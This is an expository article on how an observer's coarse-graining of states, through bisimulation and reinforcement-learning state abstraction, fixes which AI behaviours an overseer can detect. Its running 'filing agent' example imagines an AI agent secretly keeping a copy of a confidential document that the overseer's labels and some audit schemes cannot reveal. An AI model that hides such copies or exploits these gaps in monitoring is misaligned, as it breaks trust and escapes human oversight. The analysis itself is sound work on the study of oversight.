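# How the observer's coarse-graining determines which model behaviours count as explained

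## What a coarse-graining is and why an explanation depends on it

A coarse-graining is a rule that sorts the detailed states or behaviours of a system into classes and records only the class each one belongs to. Physicists coarse-grain a gas when they describe it by its pressure and temperature and ignore the individual molecules. Engineers coarse-grain a computer program when it has too many states to check one by one. Anyone who explains what an AI model does is also coarse-graining, usually without using the word. A large neural network holds billions of internal numbers, and an explanation short enough to read has to treat many settings of those numbers as the same. Which settings it may merge depends on what the observer can tell apart or has decided to care about. So an explanation can fully meet its own standard and still leave out a harm that is present in some of the cases it merges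 and absent in others.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives a small example. In the Land of Oz, each day brings sun, rain or snow, with probabilities that depend on the weather the day before. Swapping rain with snow leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a rainy day and a snowy day are equally likely to be followed by sun. If we merge rain and snow into "bad" weather, the two-state model (sun, bad) therefore forecasts good and bad days exactly as well as the three-state model does. But it is useless to a driver who wants to know whether there will be snow on the road, because it no longer distinguishes snow from rain.

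### Observers, partitions and quotients

An observer is anyone or anything that receives information about a system, such as a person reading a log or a monitoring program. An overseer is an observer responsible for judging whether a model is safe. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, treat an observation as a function from the full state of a system to a reading. States that give the same reading belong to the same class. Every state gives exactly one reading, so it belongs to exactly one class. Such a division is called a partition. Different instruments can produce the same partition. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume groups the states in the same way as measuring temperature and entropy.

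Real readings are noisy, so *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) puts two states in one class when the reading has the same probability distribution in both. In one example, an idealised single camera, with no texture, motion or known scale to help, produces the same image for corridors of different depths. A bigger network or more training data would not recover the depth, because the camera never recorded it.

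One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it makes every distinction the other makes. The class in the finer partition therefore determines the class in the coarser one. A description of a fluid by its density in each small region is finer than a description by its overall average density. In many pairs of partitions, neither is finer than the other, and Shalizi and Moore call such pairs incomparable.

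Replacing each class with a single state gives a smaller model, the quotient. If the original system changes over time, the quotient should change with it. According to Jenner (2023) in *Research agenda*, letting the system take a step and then merging its states must give the same result as merging first and then letting the quotient take a step. This condition holds only if all members of a class step into the same class or, when steps are random, have the same probability of stepping into each class. A quotient that meets the condition without error is called exact.

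Exactness alone, though, can't determine which distinctions are worth keeping. Jenner points out that a coarse-graining is trivially exact if it merges no states or if it merges all of them. Shalizi and Moore make the second point about physics. If we put every possible state into a single class, we can correctly predict that the system will still be in that class tomorrow.

In *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, Li (2026) has the observer declare a family of responses (outputs, predictions, consequences of certain actions) and then merge the states that agree on all of them. A different family can give a different quotient. Li warns that closeness alone may not sort states into classes. If three states have values 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the tolerance is 1, the first is close to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third are too far apart. An approximate scheme therefore has to start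 from a partition and then limit how much the response may vary inside each class.

### What an explanation may discard

Jenner distinguishes two kinds of detail that a simplified account of a computation can drop. It can drop detail about the input-output behaviour, for instance by keeping only the five most significant digits of the answer, or about the internal workings, as pseudocode does when it includes the step "sort the list" without specifying a sorting algorithm. An account that loses some of the behaviour must also lose some of the workings, because anyone who has the exact workings can run them and recover the behaviour. But an account can lose some of the workings and keep all of the behaviour, as the pseudocode does if it determines every output.

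People who reverse-engineer neural networks can mean two things when they call an explanation faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activity, layer by layer, on inputs from a chosen distribution. An explanation that produces the same outputs by a different algorithm is only behaviourally faithful.

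Jenner concedes that a simple program guaranteed to behave much like the network would be enormously useful even if it worked in a completely different way, but the guarantee is hard to get. Jenner hypothesises, without much argument, that approximating the network's internal structure is the most tractable way to approximate its behaviour across many inputs. On a narrow range of inputs, one could train a simpler model to copy the network, but nothing would ensure that the copy generalises as the original does.

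Both kinds are instances of a more general definition, in which a simple model faithfully explains a detailed one if it matches it in every respect that a chosen standard requires. Someone must choose several parts of that standard. One is the set of situations to compare. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input or each internal concept contributed to an output. The scores must predict, to within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated family of interventions, such as masking a word. Another part is the measure of error. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) ask that an explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers to within some error. The interpreter chooses how to measure that error, and they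 conclude that faithfulness is relative. A third part is how to combine many comparisons into one score. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) deliberately leaves this open, along with the error measure and the interventions, because safety may demand a perfect match on some inputs and a much looser one on others.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses an observer to test whether a language model's explanations are faithful. The observer sees the model's answer to a question, once with the model's explanation and once without, and tries to predict the model's answer to a nearby question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. Whoever runs the test decides which questions count as nearby.

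Once somebody has fixed a standard for faithfulness, whether an explanation meets it is a fact about the network, not a matter of opinion. But two people with different standards can both be right when one calls an explanation of a network faithful and the other says the same explanation isn't.

### The filing agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that works on a confidential document, files it, takes it out again to work on it, and so on. The agent may or may not hold a secret copy. Call this the filing agent. It has five states and responds to two actions, "next" and "audit":

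| State | What is going on | What the overseer sees | After "next" | After "audit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W0 | working, no secret copy | working | F0 | W0 |
| W1 | working, secret copy | working | F1 | W1 |
| F0 | filed, no secret copy | filed | W0 | F0 |
| F1 | filed, secret copy | filed | W1 | L |
| L | leak alarm | alarm | L | L |

The harm is the secret copy, which is present in W1 and F1 and absent in W0 and F0. L also counts as harmful, since only an agent with a copy can reach it, but no other state shares its label, so the label is unambiguous.

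The overseer's three labels give three classes: {W0, W1}, {F0, F1} and {L}. The first two each mix a harmful state with a harmless one. Suppose the only action anyone takes is "next". Both working states step to filed states, both filed states step back to working states, and L steps to itself. The quotient with the three states "working", "filed" and "alarm" is therefore exact, and it predicts every label the overseer will see. But the overseer learns nothing about the copy from it. Watching for longer would not help, because the labels alternate between working and filed forever whether the agent starts in W0 or W1.

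A harm like this, present in some members of a class but not others, is a hidden harm. Whether it matters depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer who only wants to know when the document will be back in its file needs only the three-state model.

### The test for a hidden harm

A partition can express a harm if and only if the harm is constant on every class. Expressing the harm requires a rule that determines it from the class alone. Such a rule gives the same verdict on any two states in the same class, so if the states differ in the harm, the verdict is wrong for one of them. Conversely, if the harm is constant on every class, checking any one member of a class gives the correct verdict for all of them.

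Jiao and colleagues prove this for any task that requires telling states apart. They also give an equivalent condition, that the observer's partition must be at least as fine as the one that groups states by harm alone. The underlying mathematics is standard, as they say. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses the same condition for model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software. There, a formula "respects" an abstraction if it never separates two states that the abstraction merges.

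For the filing agent, sorting by the harm gives two classes, {W0, F0} and {W1, F1, L}. Neither this partition nor the overseer's refines the other. Sorting by the harm also yields an exact quotient, even with "audit" allowed, because neither action takes the agent from one class to the other. So with "next" as the only action, the filing agent has at least two exact simplifications, and exactness gives no reason to prefer either. One tracks the labels but omits the copy, while the other tracks the copy but does not distinguish working from filed.

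Jiao and colleagues work out how badly an overseer does when the test fails, for the case of two equally likely states that call for different verdicts. The lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two states give to any observable event. If the states look identical, TV stays at zero however often the overseer repeats the same observation, and the overseer can do no better than toss a coin.

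The error rate can look far better than this when the harm is rare. Suppose one filing agent in a thousand keeps a copy. An overseer who always answers "no copy" is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, but misses every agent that keeps one. For this reason, Jiao and colleagues distinguish structural risk, an average that shrinks as the harm gets rarer, from structural ambiguity, which measures the worst conflict inside any class, however improbable it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar danger in the study of circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think produce a given behaviour. A circuit that accounts for average behaviour may miss a pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

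Repeated observation fails to distinguish the states only while the observer keeps making the same observation. Li imagines two situations that have the same outcome under the action "wait" but different outcomes under "use". An agent that only waits has no grounds for treating them as equivalent. Here, "next" corresponds to "wait" and "audit" to "use". An audit of a working agent reveals nothing, but an audit of a filed agent leaves F0 unchanged and sends F1 to the alarm. Allowing "audit" therefore makes the three-state quotient inexact, because "filed" now has two possible successors under that action.

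The overseer could keep the three classes anyway and let the quotient make any move that some member of the class can make. Clarke and colleagues do this and prove that if a property that must hold along every possible path holds of the quotient, it also holds of the real system, provided that its basic formulas respect the abstraction. But the quotient can give false alarms, where a property fails in the quotient but holds of the real system. If the green and yellow of a traffic light are merged into "go", the quotient contains an endless run of "go", so nobody can use it to prove that the light always turns red again, though it does. Similarly, the three-state quotient of the filing agent contains the path working, filed, alarm, which an agent starting in W0 can never follow. The overseer now has a reason to suspect every agent but cannot tell which ones have the copy. The guarantee also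 does not cover "a secret copy exists", because that formula does not respect the overseer's partition.

Researchers have proposed four main answers to which differences a faithful explanation must preserve. Bisimulation keeps every difference that an interaction could reveal, as the audit does here. State abstraction, from reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), keeps what an agent needs to choose its actions. Causal abstraction keeps the effects of interventions on variables the explainer has chosen, and a fourth approach uses the system's own dynamics to define the classes. Researchers disagree about whether the map from network to explanation must be restricted, and whether matching outputs and good averages are enough to test an explanation. They also disagree about whether anyone can tell a harmful mechanism from a harmless one that looks like it, and whether training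 moves harmful behaviour to where the overseer cannot see it.

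## Preserving every difference that an interaction could reveal

In the Land of Oz, rain and snow can share a class because sun is equally likely to follow either. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the general rule in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A chain is lumpable for a given partition if it meets the condition for an exact quotient, which is that all members of a class have the same probability of moving into any given class. The classes then form a Markov chain of their own, whatever state the original chain starts in.

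Lumpability alone is not enough for an overseer because, like exactness in general, it does not settle which partition to use. A Markov chain, such as the model of the weather in Oz, also has no actions, whereas an overseer can question, restart or audit an agent. Bisimulation addresses both problems by merging two states only if they look the same now and every action leads from them to each group of merged states with the same probability. No experiment made up of those actions, however long or clever, can then distinguish merged states.

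### Two drinks machines

A record of what a system did can leave out what else it could have done. Imagine two drinks machines. The first takes a coin and then always offers both tea and coffee. The second takes a coin and then, with no outward sign, offers either both or only tea. Both machines produce the same two kinds of receipt, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee". But a customer who wants coffee can always get it from the first machine and only sometimes from the second.

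The example comes, without the drinks, from van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time* (1990), a comparison of eleven definitions of when two processes are the same. (A process is the behaviour of any system that performs actions.) Van Glabbeek motivates most of the definitions by imagining an observer in front of a black box. Extra switches, lamps and buttons on the box give the observer more ways to tell processes apart. Six of the definitions form a chain from coarsest to finest:

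| Equivalence | What the observer can do |
| --- | --- |
| Trace | Read the name of each action as it happens |
| Completed trace | Also notice when the process has stopped |
| Failures | Also block some actions and see whether the process stalls |
| Readiness | Also see, when it stalls, which blocked actions it was ready to perform |
| Ready simulation | Also copy the process at any moment and test the copies separately |
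| Bisimulation | Also be sure that the copies have gone through every possible outcome |

The drinks machines are equivalent under the first two definitions, but the failures observer can separate them, because with tea blocked the second machine sometimes stalls after the coin and the first never does. Some definitions outside this chain are incomparable with the failures definition. For example, an observer who can copy the process, but has no switches or lamps and cannot tell when it has stopped, separates some processes that the failures observer cannot, and misses some differences that the failures observer detects. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Process Semantics* (2013) makes a similar distinction between observations that could be written in a notebook as a list and observations that branch.

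The power in the last row is the oddest. Robin Milner, who helped found the field, pictured it as control over the weather. Whenever the process could go more than one way, the weather determines which way it goes. The observer repeats the experiment in every kind of weather, and only then can conclude that something cannot happen.

Milner and Matthew Hennessy also described this equivalence with a small formal language. Its sentences use "and", "not" and "it is possible to do this action and reach a state where...". By the Hennessy–Milner theorem, if each action has only finitely many possible outcomes, two processes are bisimilar if and only if the same sentences are true of both. So whenever two such processes are not bisimilar, some finite sentence describes the difference. For the drinks machines, one such sentence is "it is possible to insert a coin and reach a state where coffee is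 not possible", which is true only of the second machine.

Van Glabbeek reports the objection that no realistic observer could control the "weather", the conditions that determine a system's nondeterministic choices. He adds that an observer who could would learn more than bisimulation captures. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou have the observer repeat experiments instead. If every possible step has a fixed probability, an observer who repeats an experiment often enough can be as confident as they like of having seen every outcome. But that observer can also estimate the probabilities, which Milner's definition ignores.

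Larsen and Skou therefore required merged states to have exactly the same probability of stepping into each class. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, summarise Larsen and Skou's two main results. States are equivalent in this sense, or bisimilar, exactly when they agree on every sentence of a probabilistic version of the Hennessy–Milner language, and exactly when a certain class of tests cannot separate them. Van Breugel and colleagues extend the second result to systems with a continuum of states, using only simple tests, each a finite tree of actions. Two states are bisimilar if and only if they pass every such test with the same probability. Deng and Feng, in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, give an elementary proof for finite systems.

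Probabilistic bisimulation assumes an observer who can copy a system and repeat tests on it. This is awkward with a drinks machine but fairly easy with software. Anyone who has saved the full state of an AI agent and its simulated surroundings can restart both from the same point many times, so the assumption is more realistic for AI than for most machines.

Van Glabbeek thinks the right equivalence depends on how people will use the system, but the 2001 version of *The Linear Time* gives a reason to choose a very fine one. Engineers who verify a system often don't know all the ways its surroundings will interact with it, and somebody may later move it to surroundings that can do more. If the engineers used an equivalence only just fine enough for the first setting, they must redo the whole verification once an observer can see a little more. Van Glabbeek calls bisimulation a "safe bet" because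 it is hard to imagine surroundings that could tell bisimilar processes apart.

This is what happened to the filing agent. Its three-state model was exact until somebody introduced the audit.

There is also a case for the coarsest equivalence that meets the present need. It treats more processes as equivalent, so an engineer may be able to prove two systems equivalent even when they are not bisimilar. It is no harder to use, since any proof of bisimilarity also proves the coarser equivalence. For an overseer, the choice depends mostly on whether the list of possible experiments is likely to grow.

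### Refining the filing agent

A decision process has states, actions and a probability for each result of an action. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for bisimulation in such a process. Two equivalent states must earn the same immediate reward under each action, and each action must give them the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. The overseer of the filing agent sees labels but no rewards, so here the first condition is that equivalent states have the same label.

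Several partitions may satisfy both conditions, but the useful one is the single coarsest, which we can find by partition refinement. We first group the states by label. Then, in each round, we split any class whose members differ, under some action, in their probability of moving into one of the current classes. We stop when a round splits nothing.

If "next" is the only action, the procedure stops at once, because the quotient by label is already exact. With "audit" added, it takes two rounds to reach the final partition:

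| Stage | Classes | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | {W0, W1}, {F0, F1}, {L} | The labels |
| Round 1 | {W0, W1}, {F0}, {F1}, {L} | "Audit" leaves F0 filed but sends F1 to the alarm |
| Round 2 | {W0}, {W1}, {F0}, {F1}, {L} | "Next" takes W0 to F0 and W1 to F1, which are now in different classes |

The number of rounds needed to separate two states equals the number of actions in the experiment that tells them apart. The filed states, F0 and F1, need one action, "audit", while the working states need two, "next" and then "audit". An overseer who stopped after round 1 would have a model that separates F0 from F1 but does not reveal the copy while the agent is working.

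The final partition can express the harm, but it has five classes, one for each state, so it doesn't simplify the original agent. Sorting by the harm alone also gave an exact quotient, with only two classes. Bisimulation rules out that smaller quotient because the quotient merges working with filed. The overseer can see the difference between those two but may not care about it.

The filing agent is also deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result. According to van Glabbeek, the different equivalences coincide for deterministic processes. An overseer who can choose the actions and record the labels therefore learns as much about this agent as one who can also duplicate the agent at will. If "audit" is not on the list of actions, neither overseer learns anything about the copy. W0 and W1 are then bisimilar, so even the finest observer in the table cannot detect the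 harm.

### Measuring how different two states are

Exact bisimulation is fragile. Suppose that auditing F1 raises the alarm only with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in F1. F0 and F1 then belong in different classes however small p is, and in the same class if p is zero. A bisimulation metric replaces this yes-or-no answer with a distance. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, give the standard definition, which comes from Ferns and colleagues:

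d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

The first term compares the immediate rewards R. The second compares the distributions P over next states, using the Wasserstein distance W. If we think of a distribution as a pile of sand, W is the least average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. d measures the distances travelled, so it appears on both sides of the equation. As long as c_T is below 1, exactly one d satisfies the equation. Two states are at distance zero exactly when the coarsest bisimulation merges them.

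To apply this to the filing agent, let c_T = c, and let the first term be 1 − c when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Any state other than L is then at distance 1 from L. Let x be the distance between F0 and F1. An audit separates the two with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, so x = c[p + (1 − p)x], which gives x = cp / (1 − c + cp). The working states are one step further from the alarm, so the distance between them is cx.

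With c = 0.9 and a perfect audit, the filed states are 0.9 apart and the working states 0.81. If the audit works only one time in a hundred, the distances fall to about 0.083 and 0.074. They fall because the harm, though just as serious, takes longer to show, and the metric gives less weight to later steps. An overseer who merges any states less than 0.1 apart would then put agents with and without a copy in the same class. With c = 0.999, the filed states are 0.91 apart even with the poor audit, because a patient overseer can keep auditing until the alarm goes off.

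According to Kemertas and Jepson, if all merged states are within 2ε of each other, the best achievable value in the merged model differs from the true one by at most 2ε / (c_R(1 − γ)). Here γ is the agent's discount factor per step, and c_T must be at least γ. They also note that taking the maximum over actions is pessimistic, since one unusual action is enough to push two states apart. A later version of the metric, by Pablo Castro, compares states only under the policy the agent follows. That makes sense for training but is risky for oversight, because the distance between F0 and F1 is zero if the policy always chooses "next".

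### Observers with limited memory

A real overseer has limited memory and time. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) works out which distinctions such an observer can make by choosing actions and receiving observations, without ever seeing the state itself. The observer's probes are automatic controllers with at most m memory nodes each. A controller selects its next action, possibly at random, according to its current node, and the observation that comes back determines the next node. Each interaction lasts T steps.

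A history is the list of observations so far. For a given controller, Nixon compares two histories of the same length by measuring the Wasserstein distance between the probability distributions of the remaining observations after each one. The distance between the histories is the largest of these values across a chosen family of controllers. Histories at distance zero from each other go into the same class.

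Nixon proves that the resulting quotient gives every controller in the family exactly the same distribution of observations as the original system. No model built from histories can do this with fewer classes, and the quotient is unique except for the names of its classes. In the classical Myhill–Nerode theorem, which is about machines that read strings of symbols, two beginnings of a string belong to the same class when no ending can distinguish them. In Nixon's version, the ending is an interaction in which the controller can react to what it sees.

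A smaller family of controllers gives a coarser quotient. The maximum over a family cannot exceed the maximum over a larger family that contains it, so histories at distance zero for the larger family are also at distance zero for the smaller one.

Memory and timing matter even for the filing agent. A controller with one memory node, no clock and no randomness must repeat the same action forever. Repeating "next" never reveals the copy, and neither does repeating "audit" on an agent that is working, so this observer cannot distinguish an agent that starts in W0 from one that starts in W1. A controller with a clock can separate them by choosing "next" at the first step and "audit" at the second. A controller that tosses a coin at each step can also separate them, because it chooses "next" and then "audit" a quarter of the time. Nixon constructs a similar case, in which a randomising one-node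 controller separates two histories that no deterministic one without a clock can. Nixon also proves that randomness never helps a controller with a clock to separate more histories.

Nixon also bounds the error from merging histories that are close but not equivalent. If histories in the same class are at most ε apart, then for every controller in the family

|V − Ṽ| ≤ L_R · T · ε

where V is the controller's expected total reward in the original system and Ṽ its expected total reward in the quotient. The constant L_R says how sensitive the reward is to differences in future observations. If two histories lead to futures that differ by some amount, their expected rewards may differ by at most L_R times that amount. At each step, the quotient's forecast is an average over histories within ε of the true one, so the reward is wrong by at most L_R · ε, and there are T steps.

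Suppose an overseer with better probes then takes over. Let δ be the largest amount by which the new overseer's distance between any two histories exceeds the old overseer's. Histories in the same class are now at most ε + δ apart, and the bound becomes L_R · T · (ε + δ). In principle, the new overseer can therefore keep the old explanation and know how large its error could be. If somebody can measure δ, this partly answers van Glabbeek's worry about having to redo everything.

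### The Tiger problem

Tiger is a standard test problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening loses 1 point and gives an unreliable hint about where the tiger is. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Nixon sets L_R to 110, the full range of the rewards. With four steps and ε = 0.25, the bound then permits an error of 110 points, while the best four-step plan Nixon finds is worth −4. Nixon accepts that the bound is vacuous here.

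The penalty depends on where the tiger is, which the observations never show directly. Two situations can lead to the same observations but very different penalties, and then no finite L_R is sufficient. The filing agent is an extreme case when "next" is the only action, because ε is then zero for W0 and W1 even though only one of them has a secret copy. Nixon's exact guarantee covers only objectives that can be calculated from the observations and actions, so it does not cover hidden harms.

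For small cases, Nixon calculates the quotients exactly. The figures below are for Tiger and compare one-node controllers without a clock to one-node controllers with one:

| Steps (T) | Histories | Classes without a clock | Classes with a clock | Gap (δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 31 | 11 | 16 | 1.315 |
| 6 | 127 | 22 | 64 | 2.077 |
| 8 | 511 | 37 | 256 | 2.795 |
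| 10 | 2,047 | 56 | 1,024 | 3.499 |

For objectives based on observations and actions, the plan chosen with the clock quotient was always as good as the best plan for the original problem, as the theorem predicts. On a 3×3 grid navigation problem, the two families gave identical partitions, with 22 classes for three steps. On Tiger the gap keeps growing. At ten steps, the bound allows an error of about 35 points even for a reward with L_R = 1, although the best score on Nixon's observation-based objective is 5. In practice, the coarser quotient never changed the decision on that objective.

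Nixon also tried Tiger's real rewards, where the exact guarantee doesn't apply, and again found no loss. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a controller with a clock and one memory node cannot act on what it has heard. Opening a door is then a blind guess that loses 45 points on average. The best it can do is listen at every step, which scores −10 over ten steps whether or not its model of the tiger is good.

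### Too fine to read and too slow to compute

The table also supports the main objection to this approach, which is that an exact explanation can be too large to read. After ten steps nothing remains to be observed, so all 1,024 complete histories fall into one class. With a clock, each of the 1,023 shorter histories gets its own class. The same is true of all the Tiger and grid problems for which Nixon reports exact clock quotients. Tiger has only two hidden states, yet its exact explanation for an observer with a clock and almost no memory has over a thousand classes.

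Preserving every difference also takes a lot of computation. For ten steps of Tiger, finding the best plan took about 1.1 seconds on the original problem and about 1,200 seconds using the quotient. Nixon's method has to go through every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. If an agent could send any of a thousand messages at each step, there would be 10³⁰ histories of length ten. Nixon leaves open whether a fundamentally faster method exists. Bisimulation metrics avoid listing histories, but Kemertas and Jepson report that the standard way of computing them has a worst-case running time that grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states could take over 100,000 times as long.

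Defenders of bisimulation reply that an approximate version is enough. Kemertas and Jepson replace the Wasserstein distance with an overestimate that is quicker to compute. This preserves the guarantee, though the partition may be finer than necessary. Nixon shows that a few controllers can sometimes produce the same classes as the full set. On four-step Tiger, five of the 147 controllers with up to two nodes and no clock recovered all 16 classes, but confirming this required running all 147. Allowing some tolerance helps more. On the 3×3 grid, a tolerance of 1.0 reduced 85 histories to 4 classes, and the plan chosen with those classes was still the best available. On RockSample, a larger problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, a tolerance of 0.5 reduced 257 states to 3 and made planning about 15 times faster with no loss of value.

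How much tolerance to allow is harder to decide. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) suggests starting with a coarse model and refining it only when necessary. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's estimate of long-run reward is at most (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ). The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error comes from the simplification itself and is bounded by a bisimulation metric. A finer model would bring little benefit while the learning error is larger, so the agent should switch to one once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. In tests on small control problems, agents using this rule reached near-optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

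That would give an overseer a readable model, with detail only where it is useful. But Rosas measures both errors in reward. If the reward does not depend on the secret copy or the alarm, F0 and F1 are at distance zero, and the rule gives no grounds for separating them.

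## Preserving only what matters for reward

An overseer would want F0 and F1 in different classes even if the reward never depended on the copy. Someone building an agent usually would not, because an agent that tracks details that don't affect its reward has more to learn. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper doesn't affect the task, so the robot can treat two kitchens as the same if their dishes are in the same places and equally dirty.

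This kind of state abstraction can greatly reduce the number of states. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. A grid N squares wide and M squares long has N × M positions, but only the distance to the exit matters, so M classes are enough.

### Five abstractions, from fine to coarse

An agent's "needs" can be defined in several ways, which are easiest to distinguish in terms of values. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. Q* is Q^π for the best possible policy, and V*(s) is the largest Q* value in state s.

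In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the schemes then in use into five types. Abel gives the definitions, each of which says what two states must have in common if they share a class:

| Abstraction | What states in the same class must share |
| --- | --- |
| Model-irrelevance | The reward for each action, and the probability that each action leads into each class |
| Q^π-irrelevance | Q^π for every action and every policy |
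| Q*-irrelevance | Q* for every action |
| a*-irrelevance | The best action and its value |
| π*-irrelevance | The best action |

Model-irrelevance is bisimulation with rewards in place of the overseer's labels. The list runs from fine to coarse because each requirement implies the next. If two states offer the same rewards and lead into the same classes with the same probabilities, they have the same value under any policy that acts the same way throughout each class. The best policy is one such policy, so the states also have the same Q* values. If their Q* values match for every action, they also share the best action and its value.

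### The filing agent with a reward

Suppose the filing agent earns 1 each time it files the document, which it does by taking "next" in W0 or W1. It earns nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Its best policy is always to choose "next". A working agent then earns 1 on every second step, so its value is 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.263. A filed agent waits one step longer, so its value is 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737. The agent earns nothing after the alarm has gone off.

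| State | Q* for "next" | Q* for "audit" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W0 | 5.263 | 4.737 |
| W1 | 5.263 | 4.737 |
| F0 | 4.737 | 4.263 |
| F1 | 4.737 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 |

The coarsest partition of each type follows from these numbers and the agent's transitions:

| Abstraction | Classes | When the classes reveal the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-irrelevance | {W0}, {W1}, {F0}, {F1}, {L} | Always |
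| Q^π-irrelevance | {W0}, {W1}, {F0}, {F1}, {L} | Always |
| Q*-irrelevance | {W0, W1}, {F0}, {F1}, {L} | While the document is filed, and after an alarm |
| a*-irrelevance | {W0, W1}, {F0, F1}, {L} | Only after an alarm |
| π*-irrelevance | {W0, W1, F0, F1, L} | Never |

For the second row, a policy that sees only the labels has to audit some of the time to separate W0 from W1. Always choosing "next" gives the two states the same value. So does working normally and then auditing forever once the document is filed, because an agent stuck in F0 earns no more than one stuck in L, and both working states are worth exactly 1. If the policy tosses a fair coin whenever the document is filed, W0 is worth 3.79 and W1 only 1.68, because an audit will eventually stop the agent with the copy from earning.

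Q*-irrelevance ignores that policy because no agent trying to maximise this reward would follow it. It therefore no longer separates working states by whether there is a copy. It still separates filed states this way, because an audit there would be a much worse mistake for an agent with a copy. Under a*-irrelevance, how bad a mistake is no longer matters, and the classes are exactly the overseer's three labels. π*-irrelevance has a single class, which amounts to the instruction "always choose next". This describes the best policy completely and correctly, but a reader can't learn from it whether there is a copy or whether the alarm has gone off.

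If "audit" is not available, W0 and W1 are bisimilar, as before, so all five abstractions merge them.

### How much an agent can safely forget

According to Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, the best policy in the merged model is also a best policy in the real environment for the first four of the five abstractions, but it may not be for the fifth, π*-irrelevance.

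Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms. The best action in each is to open a box, which gives 10 points in the left room and 1 in the right. The agent loses 1 point by walking left and none by walking right. π*-irrelevance puts the two rooms in one class because the best action is the same in both. Both rooms then have the same value in the merged model, some average of the two original values, so an agent that plans with it goes right to save a point. a*-irrelevance prevents this by also requiring states in the same class to have equal values.

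Learning is harder than planning because the agent has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate for each class and action and adjusts it after every step. Walsh and colleagues report that it converges to the right answer with the first three abstractions. With a*-irrelevance, the estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, although the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. With π*-irrelevance, they can settle on values that produce a bad policy.

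In the filing agent example, a*-irrelevance leaves the class "filed" without a single value for "audit". The value is 4.263 if the agent has no copy and 0 if it has one, so the estimate depends on the mix of agents in the data. But every weighted average of those two numbers is below 4.737, so the agent still chooses "next".

Walsh and colleagues also built a small grid world with two extra variables, a counter and a colour. The counter affects nothing. Raising the colour is a wasted action, and the penalty for it grows as the colour gets higher. Q*-irrelevance keeps the agent's position and the colour, because the colour changes the penalty for a bad action. a*-irrelevance keeps only the position, since a good agent never takes that action. π*-irrelevance keeps only one of the two coordinates, and planning with that alone gives a suboptimal policy. Of the five abstractions, a*-irrelevance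 therefore gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning. For the filing agent, the a*-irrelevance model does not show the copy until the alarm goes off.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) weaken the conditions further in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*. They let each abstract state stand for a fixed mixture of real states. For every policy in the real environment, there must be an abstract policy under which mixing and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then mixing. The value of an abstract state is then the same mixture of the real values, and the best abstract policies correspond to the best real ones. When no such match exists, they find the nearest one and bound the error. An overseer who reads values from such a model sees averages over each mixture, not the values of the individual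 states in it.

### Merging states that are only similar

Exact abstraction has two practical problems. Few situations in a realistic environment are exactly alike, and finding the states that share Q* usually means solving the very problem the abstraction was supposed to simplify. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow states in one class to differ by up to ε. They then bound the loss, which is how much worse the merged model's best policy can do in the real environment than the true best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions:

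| What states in a class must nearly share | Greatest possible loss |
| --- | --- |
| Q* for every action | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| Rewards and transition probabilities | 2ε[1 + γ(\|S\| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³ |
| Each action's share of the total Q* | 2ε[\|A\| / (1 − γ) + k] / (1 − γ)² |
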